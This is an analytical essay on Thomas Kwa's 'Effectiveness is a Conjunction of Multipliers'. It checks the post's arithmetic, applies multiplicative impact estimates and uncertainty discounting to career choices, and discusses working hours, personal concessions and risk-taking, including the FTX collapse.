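# "Effectiveness is a Conjunction of Multipliers" (Thomas Kwa, 2022) and how to use it in choosing a career

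## What the post argues, and whether its arithmetic holds

In *Effectiveness is a Conjunction of Multipliers*, a short essay published on the Effective Altruism Forum on 25 March 2022, Thomas Kwa argues that a person's impact depends on choices whose effects multiply. Someone who gets nearly all of these choices right but one wrong may therefore do only a small part of the good they could have done. Kwa is an AI researcher who has worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and METR, both AI safety organisations, and is now at OpenAI.

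Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find and do what helps others most. Its members work on global poverty, farmed animals, pandemics and the risks of advanced AI, among other things. Much of the movement rests on the belief that some ways of helping achieve far more than others. According to its own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, some charities help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others with the same resources.

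Kwa presented the essay as a sharper statement of a familiar idea, since others had multiplied such differences together before 2022. The philosopher Toby Ord compared charities this way in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *The value of money going to different groups* (2017). A dollar does about 120 times as much good for someone who receives cash from the charity GiveDirectly as for an American on the median income. If a malaria charity does ten times as much good with the dollar as GiveDirectly, the two figures multiply to 1,200. Kwa extended the multiplication to the donor, adding how much the donor earns, what share of it they give away, and how much risk they accept. These factors are separate from the formula of problem, opportunity and fit that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours uses.

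### Ana and the eight multipliers

Kwa's example is Ana, a hypothetical junior software engineer in Silicon Valley who earns $150,000 a year and spends 10% of it on socks, which she gives anonymously to her colleagues. Kwa lists eight changes that would make her altruism go further. Each is a multiplier, a choice that scales her impact by some factor regardless of her other choices. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from Kwa's factors.

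| Change | Factor | Running product | Share of the total left if Ana misses only this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socks for local homeless people, not colleagues | 40 | 40 | 2.5% |
| Socks for the poorest people in the world | 10 | 400 | 10% |
| Cash, not socks | 2 | 800 | 50% |
| Malaria nets, not cash | 8 | 6,400 | 12.5% |
| Farmed animal welfare, not human welfare | 10 | 64,000 | 10% |
| A salary of $600,000 through better-paid work, longer hours and negotiation | 4 | 256,000 | 25% |
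| Donating 80% of income, not 10% | 8 | 2,048,000 | 12.5% |
| Taking a risk on founding a charity or becoming a billionaire | 10 | 20,480,000 | 10% |

Kwa traces the eight factors to three traits. Good judgment accounts for the first four, and ambition for the last three, which multiply to 320x. Willingness to take risks matters mostly for the eighth, though Kwa acknowledges that the fifth is also risky, since Ana could be wrong about the moral standing of chickens. The eighth also depends on judgment, because a bad idea for a charity or company can do no good, or even harm.

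The last column assumes that the total is a product, so if Ana misses a multiplier of size m, that factor stays at 1 and she keeps 1/m of the total. If she misses the last multiplier, which is 10, she still does 2,048,000 times the good of the original socks, but she loses 90% of the good she could have done. If the eight factors were added instead, they would total 92, and leaving out the last one would reduce that total by 11%.

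Multiplication also makes the value of each improvement depend on the others. Switching from socks to cash doubles the value of whatever Ana is doing. If she makes only that switch, she adds as much value as her original plan of giving socks to colleagues. If she makes it after the other seven changes, she adds 10,240,000 times that much. Kwa therefore warns that a project somebody likes for other reasons will probably have one of these multipliers or none, and that adding seven or eight more will often change it beyond recognition.

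### Checking the numbers

The product of the eight factors is 20,480,000, but two of the related figures are off. The first factor, 40, comes from income. Kwa assumes that utility, or well-being, grows with the logarithm of income. Under that assumption, as Ord explains in the Centre for Effective Altruism paper, a dollar is worth 1/k as much to someone k times richer. Colleagues who earn Ana's salary of $150,000 have 30 times the income of a homeless person on $5,000, so the factor should be 30. It would be 40 only if the colleagues earned about $200,000, which is possible in Silicon Valley but isn't stated in the post. With a factor of 30, the total is 15,360,000.

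The rule also holds only for gifts that are small compared with the recipient's income. Ana's socks cost $15,000 a year. If they all went to one homeless person with an income of $5,000, the logarithmic gain would be about 14 times the colleagues' combined gain, rather than 30, so she has to spread the socks among many people. The logarithm is still a cautious choice. Ord reports that attempts to measure how steeply the value of an extra dollar falls with wealth usually give an exponent between 1 and 2. The logarithm corresponds to an exponent of 1, and at 2 the first factor would be 30 squared, or 900.

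The second error is in the figure for judgment. Kwa attributes multipliers 1 to 4 to judgment and puts their combined effect at 80,000x. Their product is 6,400x, or 64,000x if the move to farmed animals is included.

The remaining factors are correct. Ana's salary goes from $150,000 to $600,000, a factor of 4, and at 80% she gives away $480,000 a year. The final factor of 10 comes from a gamble expected to earn $6 million a year, ten times the salary. If she still gives 80%, her expected donations are $4.8 million a year, which is 320 times the original $15,000.

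Neither slip affects the argument. Kwa says in a footnote that the total could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and the share that Ana loses by missing a multiplier depends only on that multiplier's size. Even at 6,400x, the gain from judgment is 20 times the 320x from ambition.

### Whether Ana must hit every one

Kwa also makes a stronger claim, that Ana has to hit every multiplier to get more than 50% of her maximum impact. This is only just true for her list, because the smallest factor is the 2x for giving cash, and missing it leaves exactly half. The claim fails for lists with smaller factors, as a commenter pointed out with the example of 1.5x. Missing a 1.5x leaves 67%, and missing a 1.1x leaves 91%. The commenter advised concentrating on hitting as many of the big multipliers as possible and spending less effort on the small ones. But small misses compound. Missing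 two factors of 1.5 leaves 44%, and missing four leaves about 20%.

Some multipliers also come in degrees. Ana could donate something between 10% and 80%. If she gives 60%, she keeps three quarters of that factor's value, and anything above 40% gives her more than half her possible impact if everything else is in place. Kwa also estimates that most people in EA are missing at least one multiplier and so are doing less than half the good they could. Whether that is true therefore depends on each person's list of multipliers, and it holds for those missing something worth 2x or more.

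Another objection was about the chickens. One reader argued that the farmed animal multiplier cannot stack on top of the ones for poor countries and malaria nets, since nobody can give a chicken a malaria net. Moving to animals means starting the calculation from scratch, the reader thought, and the total ought to be lower. Kwa replied that the factor of 10 already compares the two options dollar for dollar. The unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life in full health, and the calculation has three inputs:

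- Campaigns that press companies to treat hens and meat chickens better produce about 40 chicken QALYs per dollar.
- Malaria nets produce about 0.01 human QALYs per dollar, because saving a life costs about $6,000 and adds about 60 years.
- About 400 chicken QALYs equal one human QALY, if neurons are the measure. Humans have some 86 billion and the red junglefowl, the ancestor of chickens, has 221 million, a ratio of 389.

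A dollar for nets is thus worth 0.01 × 400 = 4 chicken QALYs, and 40 / 4 = 10. The reply's arithmetic is correct, so the total does not change.

The first input is weaker than it looks. It comes from Rethink Priorities' *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar*, whose mean estimate Kwa gives as 41. That estimate counts the years of chicken life affected, not QALYs. A hen that moves from a cage to a barn probably gains less than a whole good year. If she gained a quarter of one, the multiplier would be 2.5. The range from 9 to 120 alone could put the multiplier anywhere between 2.25 and 30. Commenters had broader doubts about the size of the multipliers, but this one is based only on Kwa's own source.

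The exchange about chickens also suggests that several of the multipliers belong to the same choice. If the fifth factor compares chicken campaigns with nets, and the fourth compares nets with cash, then the first five are successive steps in a single choice about where the money goes, worth 64,000x in total. An Ana who pays for chicken campaigns cannot separately miss the multiplier for cash over socks. The salary and the gamble also form one choice, worth 40x, since someone who founds a company has left the $600,000 job behind. With the share donated, that makes three separate choices, and the total is still 64,000 × 40 × 8 = 20,480,000. Another commenter seems to have had this in mind when asking about a student who drops a planned career in US economic policy for AI policy because it looks more important. The commenter saw this as a single step onto a much better path rather than a combination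 of multipliers.

The 50% claim still holds after this regrouping. The smallest step down from the top of either ladder reduces Ana's impact by a factor of 10, and giving 10% rather than 80% reduces it by a factor of 8. But her task now looks different. She needs to get three large decisions right, and the first matters far more than the other two.

### Fifty directions at once

Kwa chose an example about present-day beneficiaries because the numbers are more concrete, but says the same reasoning applies to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The difficulty there is telling projects apart. One might cut the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe by 0.02%, another by 0.002% and a third not at all, yet they can look very similar from the outside. Someone who chooses the second project over the first misses a 10x multiplier.

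Kwa generalises the point by treating an action as an arrow in a space of many dimensions and measuring how good it is by the cosine of its angle to the best possible action. A perfect match scores 1 and a right angle scores 0. If an action is 90% as good as the best in each of 50 independent directions, which means about 26 degrees off in each (Kwa has 25), then on Kwa's account it does at most 0.9^50, or about 0.005, of the maximum good.

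That figure is correct if the arrow is built by successive rotations. Rotating the best action 26 degrees towards a new direction leaves 0.9 of it pointing the right way. Rotating the result 26 degrees towards a second new direction leaves 0.9 of that, and after 50 such rotations, each towards a new direction, 0.9^50 is left. But the finished arrow is 26 degrees off only in the plane containing the best action and the first new direction. Each later rotation shrinks the useful part and the existing errors by the same factor, then adds a new error at full size. The angle is therefore larger for each later direction, reaching about 89 degrees for the last.

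Kwa's wording suggests a different case, in which the action is 26 degrees off in all 50 planes at once. If the arrow extends 1 unit along the best action and tan 26° in each of the 50 other directions, its length by Pythagoras is sqrt(1 + 50 tan²26°). Its cosine with the best action is 1 divided by that length, or 0.28. Ana would then lose 72% of her impact, where Kwa's figure implies a loss of 99.5%. It would take about 160,000 simultaneous errors of this size to bring her down to 0.005.

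So the geometry doesn't independently support the multiplicative view. It produces the dramatic number only if we assume that each error scales down what the previous ones left, which is the point in question. The case for multiplication has to come from examples like Ana's, where the factors clearly multiply because the good a donation does is the amount given times the good per dollar.

### Missed multipliers and zero factors

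Missing a multiplier leaves its factor at 1, while a factor of zero makes the whole product zero, whatever the other factors are. The two are easy to confuse when people call impact multiplicative, and Kwa writes almost entirely about the first. If Ana misses her last multiplier, she still does two million times as much good as she did with the socks. But if the campaigns she pays for change nothing for any chicken, she does no good, and the high salary and the 80% make no difference.

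Kwa touches on zeros only in passing, when mentioning worthless projects and bad start-up ideas. A commenter thought this left out an obvious implication, that avoiding zeros matters much more when factors multiply than when they add. The commenter compared this to the O-ring theory in development economics, named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. In that theory, when production is a chain of tasks, one botched task can ruin everyone else's work. Another commenter gave the example of a charity with an ineffective intervention, which gains nothing from good productivity advice or from having many people willing to work for it.

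The zero factor Ana should worry about is a plan that does no good even when it goes as intended. A risk of failure does not by itself make a factor zero. Most start-ups fail, and her eighth multiplier already accounts for that, because the $6 million is an average over good and bad outcomes.

If one of Ana's multipliers is below zero, increasing the others does more harm, because a larger salary or a bolder venture then does more damage. One comment on the post cited Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his $20 billion as evidence of how well hard work can pay. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding its customers. His ambition and appetite for risk were as large as any multiplier on Ana's list, and they also made the losses larger.

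## Estimating the factors for a career option

Kwa's list of multipliers suits a donor like Ana, whose job matters mainly for its salary. Someone who hopes to do good through their work needs factors that describe the job itself. They then need to check that the factors multiply, estimate the size of each, and discount the result to allow for error.

### Listing the factors

80,000 Hours' *What does a fulfilling, high-impact career look like for you?*, part of a series on career planning, gives this formula for the long-run good a person does in a job:

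Expected impact = problem pressingness × opportunity effectiveness × personal fit

Pressingness depends on how large the problem is, how much others neglect it and how solvable it is. Opportunity effectiveness is how well the intervention works multiplied by leverage, which is 80,000 Hours' term for the amount of resources the role directs towards the intervention. Those resources can be the person's own labour, money they give or influence, or other people's time, but they count only if they would not have gone there anyway. Personal fit is how well the person would do the job over the long run. For a software engineer at a green energy company, the problem is climate change and the intervention is replacing current energy sources. The leverage comes from developing technology that others can invest in.

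The formula has no separate term for the employer, for execution or for judgment. The employer belongs under opportunity, because it largely determines the intervention and the resources. The employer's execution belongs there too, since one charity may distribute nets better than another, while the person's own execution belongs under fit. If a manager sets the tasks, judgment is one skill among several and counts towards fit. If the person chooses the projects, judgment also determines the intervention, and a founder's judgment determines nearly everything under opportunity.

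In a footnote, 80,000 Hours explains that the product is true by definition if the terms have these meanings:

- Pressingness is the good done per unit of resources spent on typical interventions for the problem.
- Opportunity effectiveness is how good the specific intervention is compared with the average one, times the resources that someone in the role typically directs.
- Personal fit is the size of the person's contribution compared with the average person on that path.

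Multiplying these factors gives an amount of good because good per unit of resources is multiplied by units of resources and by two ratios, which have no units. This is true by definition, so it isn't evidence that careers differ enormously. How much they differ depends on how much each factor varies and on whether high values of one go with high values of the others. A pressing problem may, for example, attract unusually able people, which raises the ability of the average person in the field and so lowers the same newcomer's score on fit.

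80,000 Hours uses the factors as rules of thumb that partly overlap, and doesn't expect readers to keep to the exact definitions. To assess fit, it prefers to ask how likely things are to go well, because comparing yourself with everyone else in a field is difficult and demotivating. This is fine for general reflection, but anyone who multiplies actual numbers has to use the strict definitions, or the overlaps will inflate the result.

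### Checking that the factors multiply

The idea that a person's output is a product is much older than EA. In 1957 William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, looked at how many papers the scientists in large laboratories published. In a typical laboratory more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years, and a very small group wrote a large share of the papers. Shockley suggested that a scientist has to do about eight things well to publish, among them thinking of a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write it up, and profiting from criticism. Output P is then the product of eight abilities:

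P = F1 × F2 × … × F8

Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at each of the eight factors produces about 26 times as much (1.5^8). Taking logarithms turns the product P into a sum, log P = log F1 + … + log F8. A sum of many independent terms tends towards a bell curve, so P tends towards a lognormal distribution, in which most people produce little and a few produce a great deal.

Shockley's abilities can raise output above the average as well as lower it, whereas the factors in the O-ring theory can only reduce output below its full value. The economist Michael Kremer published this theory in 1993, and it is mentioned in the comments on Kwa's post. Leaving capital aside, Kremer made a firm's expected output proportional to q1 × q2 × … × qn, with one q for each of n tasks. Each q is the average share of the product's full value that remains after a worker performs one task. A q of 0.95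 can describe a worker who always reduces the product's value by 5%, or one who ruins the product one time in twenty. A team that scores 0.99 on each of 20 tasks keeps 82% of the value, while a team that scores 0.95 on each keeps 36%.

As with Ana's multipliers, raising one q is worth more when the others are high, so in Kremer's model firms end up hiring people of similar skill. The same effort therefore achieves more in a job at an organisation that does its other steps well. But Kremer assumed that a firm cannot replace one good worker with two poor ones. Where colleagues can catch and repair a mistake, a poorly done step does much less damage.

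You can test whether two factors multiply by setting one to zero and seeing whether the other still does any good. If a charity's nets never reach the villages, its excellent data analysis achieves nothing, so supply and analysis multiply. If the analyst also volunteers at a shelter on Saturdays, that work helps the shelter even when the nets don't arrive, so its value should be added.

Two factors can overlap and count the same advantage twice, which is hard to spot. In an invented example, an analyst at a British literacy charity is considering a job at a charity that distributes malaria nets. Comparing it with her current job, she writes down 10 for a more pressing problem, 30 for a better intervention, 2 for leverage, and 0.5 for fit, because she knows schools better than clinics. The product is 300. But she got the 30 by comparing nets with reading lessons, and most of that gap is the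 difference between the two problems, which the 10 already covers. If she compares each intervention with the average one for its own problem, as the formula requires, the 30 might become 3, and the product would fall to 30.

People can make the same mistake with neglect. It raises the score for pressingness, and they are then tempted to raise the score for leverage too because hardly anyone else is doing the work.

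### Sizing them

Data are available for interventions. 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023) collects every data set that Benjamin Todd, the organisation's co-founder, could find comparing the cost-effectiveness of different solutions to a problem. The table shows how much more cost-effective the best 2.5% of interventions are than the rest in seven of these data sets.

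| Interventions compared | Best 2.5% against the median | Best 2.5% against the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Health in poor countries (Disease Control Priorities, second edition) | 52x | 11x |
| Health in poor countries (World Health Organization, incremental costs) | 93x | 16x |
| Public health in the UK | 120x | 15x |
| US social programmes with positive returns | 68x | 16x |
| Education in low- and middle-income countries | 220x | 20x |
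| Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | 18x | 8x |
| School education in the UK | 2.3x | 2.2x |

The row for US social programmes leaves out about 70 programmes, 19% of the total, that left people worse off.

Which column to use depends on the alternative. Someone who would otherwise choose at random can expect the mean, because a random choice sometimes lands on one of the best interventions. The median is the right comparison for someone whose current option is middling. The mean is often several times the median, so using the wrong column can inflate a multiplier by that much.

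Todd doubts that anyone can capture all of these differences. Most of the figures measure past results, and some of the spread is luck, just as lottery tickets are equally good bets before the draw but win different amounts. The best opportunities may also be funded already. Childhood vaccination was among the most cost-effective interventions in the data, but the Gates Foundation and aid agencies already pay for nearly all of it. 80,000 Hours therefore puts the best measurable interventions at 3 to 10 times the mean, probably nearer 3. Including work that nobody can measure in advance, such as research and lobbying, might widen the spread by another factor of 2 to 10.

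A commenter who works with climate funders replied that the data understate how much funders' options differ. The data compare direct interventions one at a time, but funders' options combine several differences, such as advocacy instead of direct action and policies that speed up a new technology instead of policies that deploy an old one. The commenter used Kwa's phrase to describe these combinations and expected real options to vary by much more than 10x.

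Todd answered that each added multiplier also adds a chance that the whole thing fails. Even if the best 1% of options did all the good, someone who could identify that 1% with certainty would do only 100 times as well as the mean. Todd thought that few people can do that, particularly in advocacy, where the chance of choosing something harmful is above 1%. Todd estimated that careful selection within a field yields 3 to 100 times the mean, with 10 as the best guess. The commenter's point still matters to anyone considering research or advocacy, since the measured data hardly cover either.

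Todd thinks the differences between problems are larger, often a hundredfold or a thousandfold. But these estimates are based on much less data, and he accepts that they need to be discounted more heavily.

The employer's execution seems to matter less. 80,000 Hours guesses that it differs by a factor of about two among organisations that look competent, and by more for complicated programmes where every step has to succeed. The employer's location can matter more than its execution. For example, the benefit of a bed net rises in proportion to the risk of infection, and malaria deaths are about five times as high in Burkina Faso as in Kenya and 50 times as high as in India.

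The remaining factor is personal fit. In 2021 Max Daniel and Todd reviewed the evidence on how much performance differs between people in the same line of work. In simpler jobs, such as cooking or delivering mail, the top 1% of workers account for 3% to 3.7% of the output, so they produce three to four times as much as the average worker. For citations, book sales, incomes and the value of start-ups, the top 1% account for anywhere from 4% to more than 80% of the total.

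80,000 Hours (2021) uses authors as an example of how such gaps arise. A book can sell any number of copies without more work from its author, writing one is complex and autonomous work, and a successful author's fans make the next book bigger. Ability explains only part of these gaps. For example, a paper may gain citations simply because it already has the most. The figures also describe people whose results are already known, whereas someone choosing a career has to predict theirs. A fit score of 20 would need strong evidence, such as an exceptional record in similar work.

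### Discounting the result

Even an accurate product of the factors covers only the good an option does directly. Brian Tomasik argues, in an essay that a commenter raised against Kwa's figures, that indirect effects make the expected differences between charities far smaller than the differences in their direct effects. Charities also train staff, spread ideas and introduce people to other causes, and a charity that is far ahead on its main measure is unlikely to be as far ahead on everything else. In Tomasik's example, charity A scores 1,000 on its main effect and charity B scores 1. On three side effects, A scores 10, 40 and −20, and B scores 0.5, 6.5 and −1. The totals are 1,030 and 7, so the difference shrinks from 1,000x to 147x.

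Movement between causes also narrows the gap in their value. If 5% of the people drawn to a useless cause later move to a valuable one, recruiting for the useless cause is about 5% as good as recruiting for the valuable one. Replaceability narrows the gap by reducing the value of a donation to an outstanding charity, which would probably have found another donor. Tomasik suspects that many charities differ in effectiveness by at most 10 to 100 times, and by less than about 5 times within a field, though some do net harm.

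In a reply under *Effectiveness is a Conjunction of Multipliers*, Kwa mostly agreed, accepting that the indirect effects of giving socks to colleagues are much larger than the direct ones, and probably at least a thousandth as large as the effects of founding a charity. On this view, Ana is mistaken about how she helps and does good or harm by accident, rather than doing one twenty-millionth of the good she could. But Kwa still thought the best interventions should beat the side effects of ordinary ones, because anyone who found a powerful side effect could aim for it directly.

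The concession lowers the total of 20 million, but it hardly changes what Ana loses near the top. Suppose her best plan does 1,000 units of direct good and every plan does 1 unit of indirect good. If she misses a 10x multiplier, she does 101 units instead of 1,001, and still loses about 90%. Tomasik's figure for charities within a field is a bigger problem for Kwa's argument. If the good options in a field differ by less than a factor of 5, choosing the wrong one can't lose someone a factor of 10.

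Errors in the factors also combine, though more slowly than the factors themselves. If the errors are independent and roughly lognormal, their variances add on the log scale. When each factor i is known to within a factor of r_i, the product is known to within

R = exp(√(Σ (ln r_i)²))

If eight factors are each known to within a factor of 2 and their errors are independent, their product is known to within a factor of exp(√8 × ln 2), or about 7. A product of 1,000 would then probably lie between 140 and 7,000. The uncertainty rises to a factor of 256 if the errors all point the same way, and to 64 if each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5. Enthusiasm for a job can easily produce correlations like that, because it nudges every estimate upwards.

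The climate team at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, ran into this problem. In a talk connected with a post by Ackva, Phelan and colleagues (2023), the speaker multiplied uncertainties of 3, 10, 10 and 10 to get 3,000. A commenter worked out that independent errors of that size combine to only about 63, and the team accepted the correction. Founders Pledge has built a tool that simulates thousands of possible values for each multiplier and allows for correlated errors. Its researchers focus on comparing options, because many uncertainties affect both options equally. Someone choosing between two malaria charities, for example, doesn't need to know how pressing malaria is.

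Choosing the option with the highest estimate adds a bias that James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse in 2006. Even if every estimate is right on average, the highest one is more likely than the others to be too high. If three options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate will on average be 0.85 standard deviations too high. With ten options, it will be 1.54 standard deviations too high. If a typical error in estimating a job's impact is a factor of 3, the best-looking of ten equally good jobs will seem about five times better than it is.

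The remedy is to pull each estimate towards what one would have expected before looking at it, and to pull harder when the estimate is less reliable. On the log scale, the adjusted figure is a weighted average:

log(adjusted) = w × log(estimate) + (1 − w) × log(prior)

The weight w is the variance of the true values among the options, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error. If the two variances are equal, w is one half. With a prior centred on 1x, whose logarithm is zero, an estimate of 100x then shrinks to its square root, 10x. If the error variance is three times the variance among the options, the estimate shrinks to about 3x. These figures are medians, and the means are somewhat higher because an option's true value can exceed the median by more than it can fall short of it.

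Corrections this large happen. The second edition of Disease Control Priorities estimated that insecticide-treated nets averted 90 years of ill health or lost life per $1,000. By 2022, the charity evaluator GiveWell's figures implied about 6, one-fifteenth as many. Todd thinks some of the fall came from donors using up the best opportunities, but most came from errors in the original estimate. Nets still remained among GiveWell's top recommendations.

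With equal variances, the analyst's 30x for the net charity shrinks to about 5.5x. But she should not discount the same factor twice. If she took her 3 for the intervention from Todd's range of 3 to 10, it already includes a correction, and she should shrink only the other three factors. Their product then falls from 10 to about 3.2, which makes the total about 9.5x. The new job still looks clearly better than the old one, but by 5 to 10 times instead of the 300 she first estimated.

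## Deciding what to give up, what to risk and what to investigate

The analyst's estimate matters only if it affects what she does next. Kwa ends *Effectiveness is a Conjunction of Multipliers* with practical advice, mostly about how hard to work, what to make room for besides impact, how much risk to take and how long to spend investigating. Readers disputed much of this advice, and Kwa reworded the post in response to some of them.

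### Hours

Kwa argues that good judgment matters more than giving your whole life to a project. If output is proportional to hours, someone who works 60% of the hours they could has 60% of their possible impact, while someone who works every available hour but misses a 10x multiplier has 10%.

In a comment on the post, Mathieu Putz questioned whether output is proportional to hours. He argued that people often have the most impact in the last year of their career, when they have the most experience and seniority. Someone who works harder reaches that level sooner and then adds an even better year, so extra hours can be worth more than average ones. He also said that the economy rewards speed. Putz thought Sam Bankman-Fried would have made far less than a fifth of his $20 billion if he had worked a fifth as hard.

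How steep would the returns have to be to overturn Kwa's comparison? Suppose output grows as hours to the power a, so that a = 1 means strict proportion. Cutting hours to 60% costs as much as missing a 10x multiplier when

0.6^a = 0.1, which gives a = ln 0.1 / ln 0.6 ≈ 4.5

Putz's point about experience suggests a smaller exponent. If the output of each hour is proportional to the hours already worked, total output grows as the square of hours, and 60% of the hours yields 36% of the output. For the exponent a to reach 4.5, every doubling of experience would have to make an hour's work 11 times as productive. With that exponent, Bankman-Fried would have made about $14 million at a fifth of the effort. Returns like that might exist where the fastest company takes the whole market, but they would be extraordinary in most jobs.

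Someone whose options differ by only 1.5x or 2x may gain as much from working more as from choosing better. If a is only 1.36, the same cut in hours halves output, which is as bad as missing a 2x multiplier.

The commenters who replied to Putz thought the exponent depends on how fast events move. It is probably high in trading, cryptocurrency and the first weeks of a pandemic, and lower in research that will only be useful decades from now. Putz accepted this, but noted that promotions and reputation also go to people who are first, and that these matter in most careers.

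Time spent working can also improve someone's judgment. Putz gave the example of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, who has spent much of his career researching hard questions. If someone shortens their week by cutting the time they spend thinking about what to work on, they may lose a multiplier as well as 40% of their output. Very long weeks carry a similar risk. In a discussion of ambition in February 2026, one commenter described friends who worked 60 to 70 hours a week and drifted into less useful, related projects, such as lab automation when they had set out to work on ageing. However long the week is, the time for choosing projects is the part to protect.

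### Concessions

Most people want other things besides impact, such as children, a comfortable workplace, a particular city, or the warm feeling of helping a cause close to them. Kwa calls the impact people give up for these things a concession and advises them to check how large it is. Spending 2% of your time on a cause you have a personal connection to loses only about 2% of your impact. You lose much more when a concession removes a multiplier. Kwa's example is an AI safety researcher who moves to Netflix because their software engineer friends think AI safety is weird.

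The same concession can reduce one person's impact much more than another's. A remote researcher loses no impact by living in a favourite town, but someone whose best opportunity by far is at a particular biosecurity lab somewhere else could lose most of theirs.

One commenter thought most of the concessions Kwa listed only reduce efficiency. Someone who sets aside 10% of their altruism budget for causes that feel good loses 10%, and a parent with enough savings can still take risks. Kwa agreed about the 10% but gave cases where the loss could exceed half. A new parent would find it very hard to found a start-up. A graduate student may spend most of their effort on unimportant problems, grant applications and office politics. Living near the main employers, in the San Francisco Bay Area for AI safety or Washington for US policy, might double someone's impact. Another commenter replied that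 settling permanently in Washington rules out getting elected to Congress.

The sharpest dispute was over having children and working in academia. An academic who was considering having a child wrote that many highly effective people are parents, academics or both, and that having children helps many of them in their work. The commenter warned that calling these choices concessions would keep EA tiny and weird. Someone else replied that such examples are weak evidence, since a person can do a great deal of good and still achieve only a tenth of what they could have.

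Kwa then edited the post, replacing one of the listed concessions, working in academia, with working in whichever of academia, industry or another setting is most comfortable. Having a child is still on the list. Kwa defended this by arguing that having children rarely gives people more impact than they would have had if they had never wanted any. But Kwa added that if going without children would make someone sad enough, having them would reduce their impact less.

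That leaves less to argue about than the heated comments suggest. People who already want a child have to compare having one with going without, because they can't choose never to have wanted one. Kwa accepts that this comparison can favour having the child. Michelle Hutchinson, who has worked at 80,000 Hours, writes in *My thoughts on parenting and having an impactful career* that having a child had little influence on which jobs she took, though she guesses that this isn't true for everyone. In Kwa's terms, she didn't lose a multiplier by becoming a parent, though she may have lost some working hours.

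Arrangements at home matter a great deal for parents with demanding careers. In a comment on Julia Wise's November 2025 post *Some hardworking dads in EA*, a GiveWell employee explained that her husband stays at home with the children and, for more than two years, brought them along on her work trips. Kwa called the post's examples inspiring and practical. They come from families who made it work, so they show that combining such a career with parenthood is possible, but not how often people manage it.

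Kwa also warns against cutting rest to the minimum, and links to Tessa Alexanian's post *Aiming for the minimum of self-care is dangerous* (2021). Alexanian had a full-time engineering job and ran biosecurity events on the side, while tracking every half-hour and cancelling plans with friends. In 2018 this contributed to a breakdown, and Alexanian spent the following month under family supervision. Alexanian argues that nobody knows where the minimum is. Someone who copes well on seven hours of sleep, and wants the least they can manage, has to try sleeping even less. They find the limit by falling below it, and then have nothing in reserve when a relative dies or a close friend moves away.

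Alexanian recommends setting better priorities instead, because the topic of a thesis matters far more than whether it takes four years or five. One reader thought the warning about self-care contradicted Kwa's advice to try much harder to avoid concessions. The current version advises people to look for a concession that sacrifices less, which mostly resolves the conflict.

### Risk

The last of Ana's multipliers comes from giving up a $600,000 salary for a gamble that earns $6 million a year on average. A 2% chance of $300 million has that average, but it pays nothing 98% of the time. Ana wants to give most of the money away, and until the best opportunities run out, her hundredth million does about as much good as her first, so she has a reason to judge the gamble by its average. Someone who wanted the money for themselves could sensibly refuse, since a second hundred million would change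 their life much less than the first.

The reasoning works if failure merely achieves nothing, but not if it can do harm. Suppose Ana does 1 unit of good with her salary, while the gamble has a 2% chance of doing 500 units. The gamble then does 10 units of good on average, ten times as much as her salary. If it also has a 10% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its average falls to zero and she should keep her job.

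Bankman-Fried was still a success story when Putz wrote about him in 2022, and another commenter thought FTX's speed was arguably part of the reason. After FTX collapsed, someone added that events since the thread had supported the case for good judgment. A court sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison in 2024 and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (ABC News, 2026) reports that an appeals court upheld his conviction in June 2026. In September he asked the Supreme Court to review it.

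We can't infer from one case how often ambitious people do harm, but Bankman-Fried's appeal shows how a calculation of expected value can go wrong. He argued that the jury should have heard evidence that his investments were sound and that investors would eventually be repaid in full. The judges held that he had defrauded FTX's customers as soon as he moved their money to his trading firm, however strongly he believed he could return it. The customers had never agreed to the risk, so he would have wronged them even if his investments had succeeded.

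Two months before FTX collapsed, Karnofsky (2022) gave a more general warning in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*. Maximising one thing means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless you are sure you have chosen the right thing. People in EA try to maximise the good they do, but they can't reliably define or measure it, and they disagree deeply about it, for example about whether a future with more people is better or worse.

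Karnofsky also worried about honesty. Many people in EA lean towards utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's well-being. It is debatable whether that view requires people to keep a promise when breaking it would free them for more valuable work. Even if only 20% of them concluded that they needn't keep such promises, the community would be unusually untrustworthy, and the other 80% would have less reason to behave well. He thought EA mostly avoided this because its members were moderate people with ordinary values. After FTX collapsed, he wrote that he would now be less reassuring.

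One commenter replied that most of the pressure on people in EA is towards moderation, because they want to be liked and live normal lives, and that they should not lose sight of what is important about maximising. That may be true of most members, but a few who take maximising to extremes can still do enormous damage. Before estimating any multipliers, someone weighing a risky career can guard against this by ruling out plans that depend on deception or on other people's money.

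In February 2026, a career adviser at 80,000 Hours, writing in a personal capacity, urged altruistic people to aim higher and work harder, citing Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, among other examples. Mo Putera replied that, on Kwa's account, judgment arguably matters more than ambition, especially because EA has less of it. Putera thought that a lack of trust, coordination and good institutions holds back work on the biggest problems more than a lack of individual intensity does. The adviser largely agreed.

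Another commenter doubted two of Kwa's multipliers. They thought that few people could quadruple their income just by being more ambitious, working longer and negotiating harder, and that someone with a decent job wouldn't increase their expected donations tenfold by founding a company. They would discount both multipliers heavily but still put them above 1.

If Ana has a one in four chance of reaching the higher salary and otherwise keeps her current one, the salary multiplier averages 1.75x instead of 4x. With entrepreneurship at 2x and the share donated still at 8x, ambition is worth 28x in total, down from 320x. The 6,400x from judgment is unaffected. But some of the disagreement is about labels, because Kwa's 4x includes moving to a better-paid industry, while the commenter would credit a good choice of field to judgment.

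### Information

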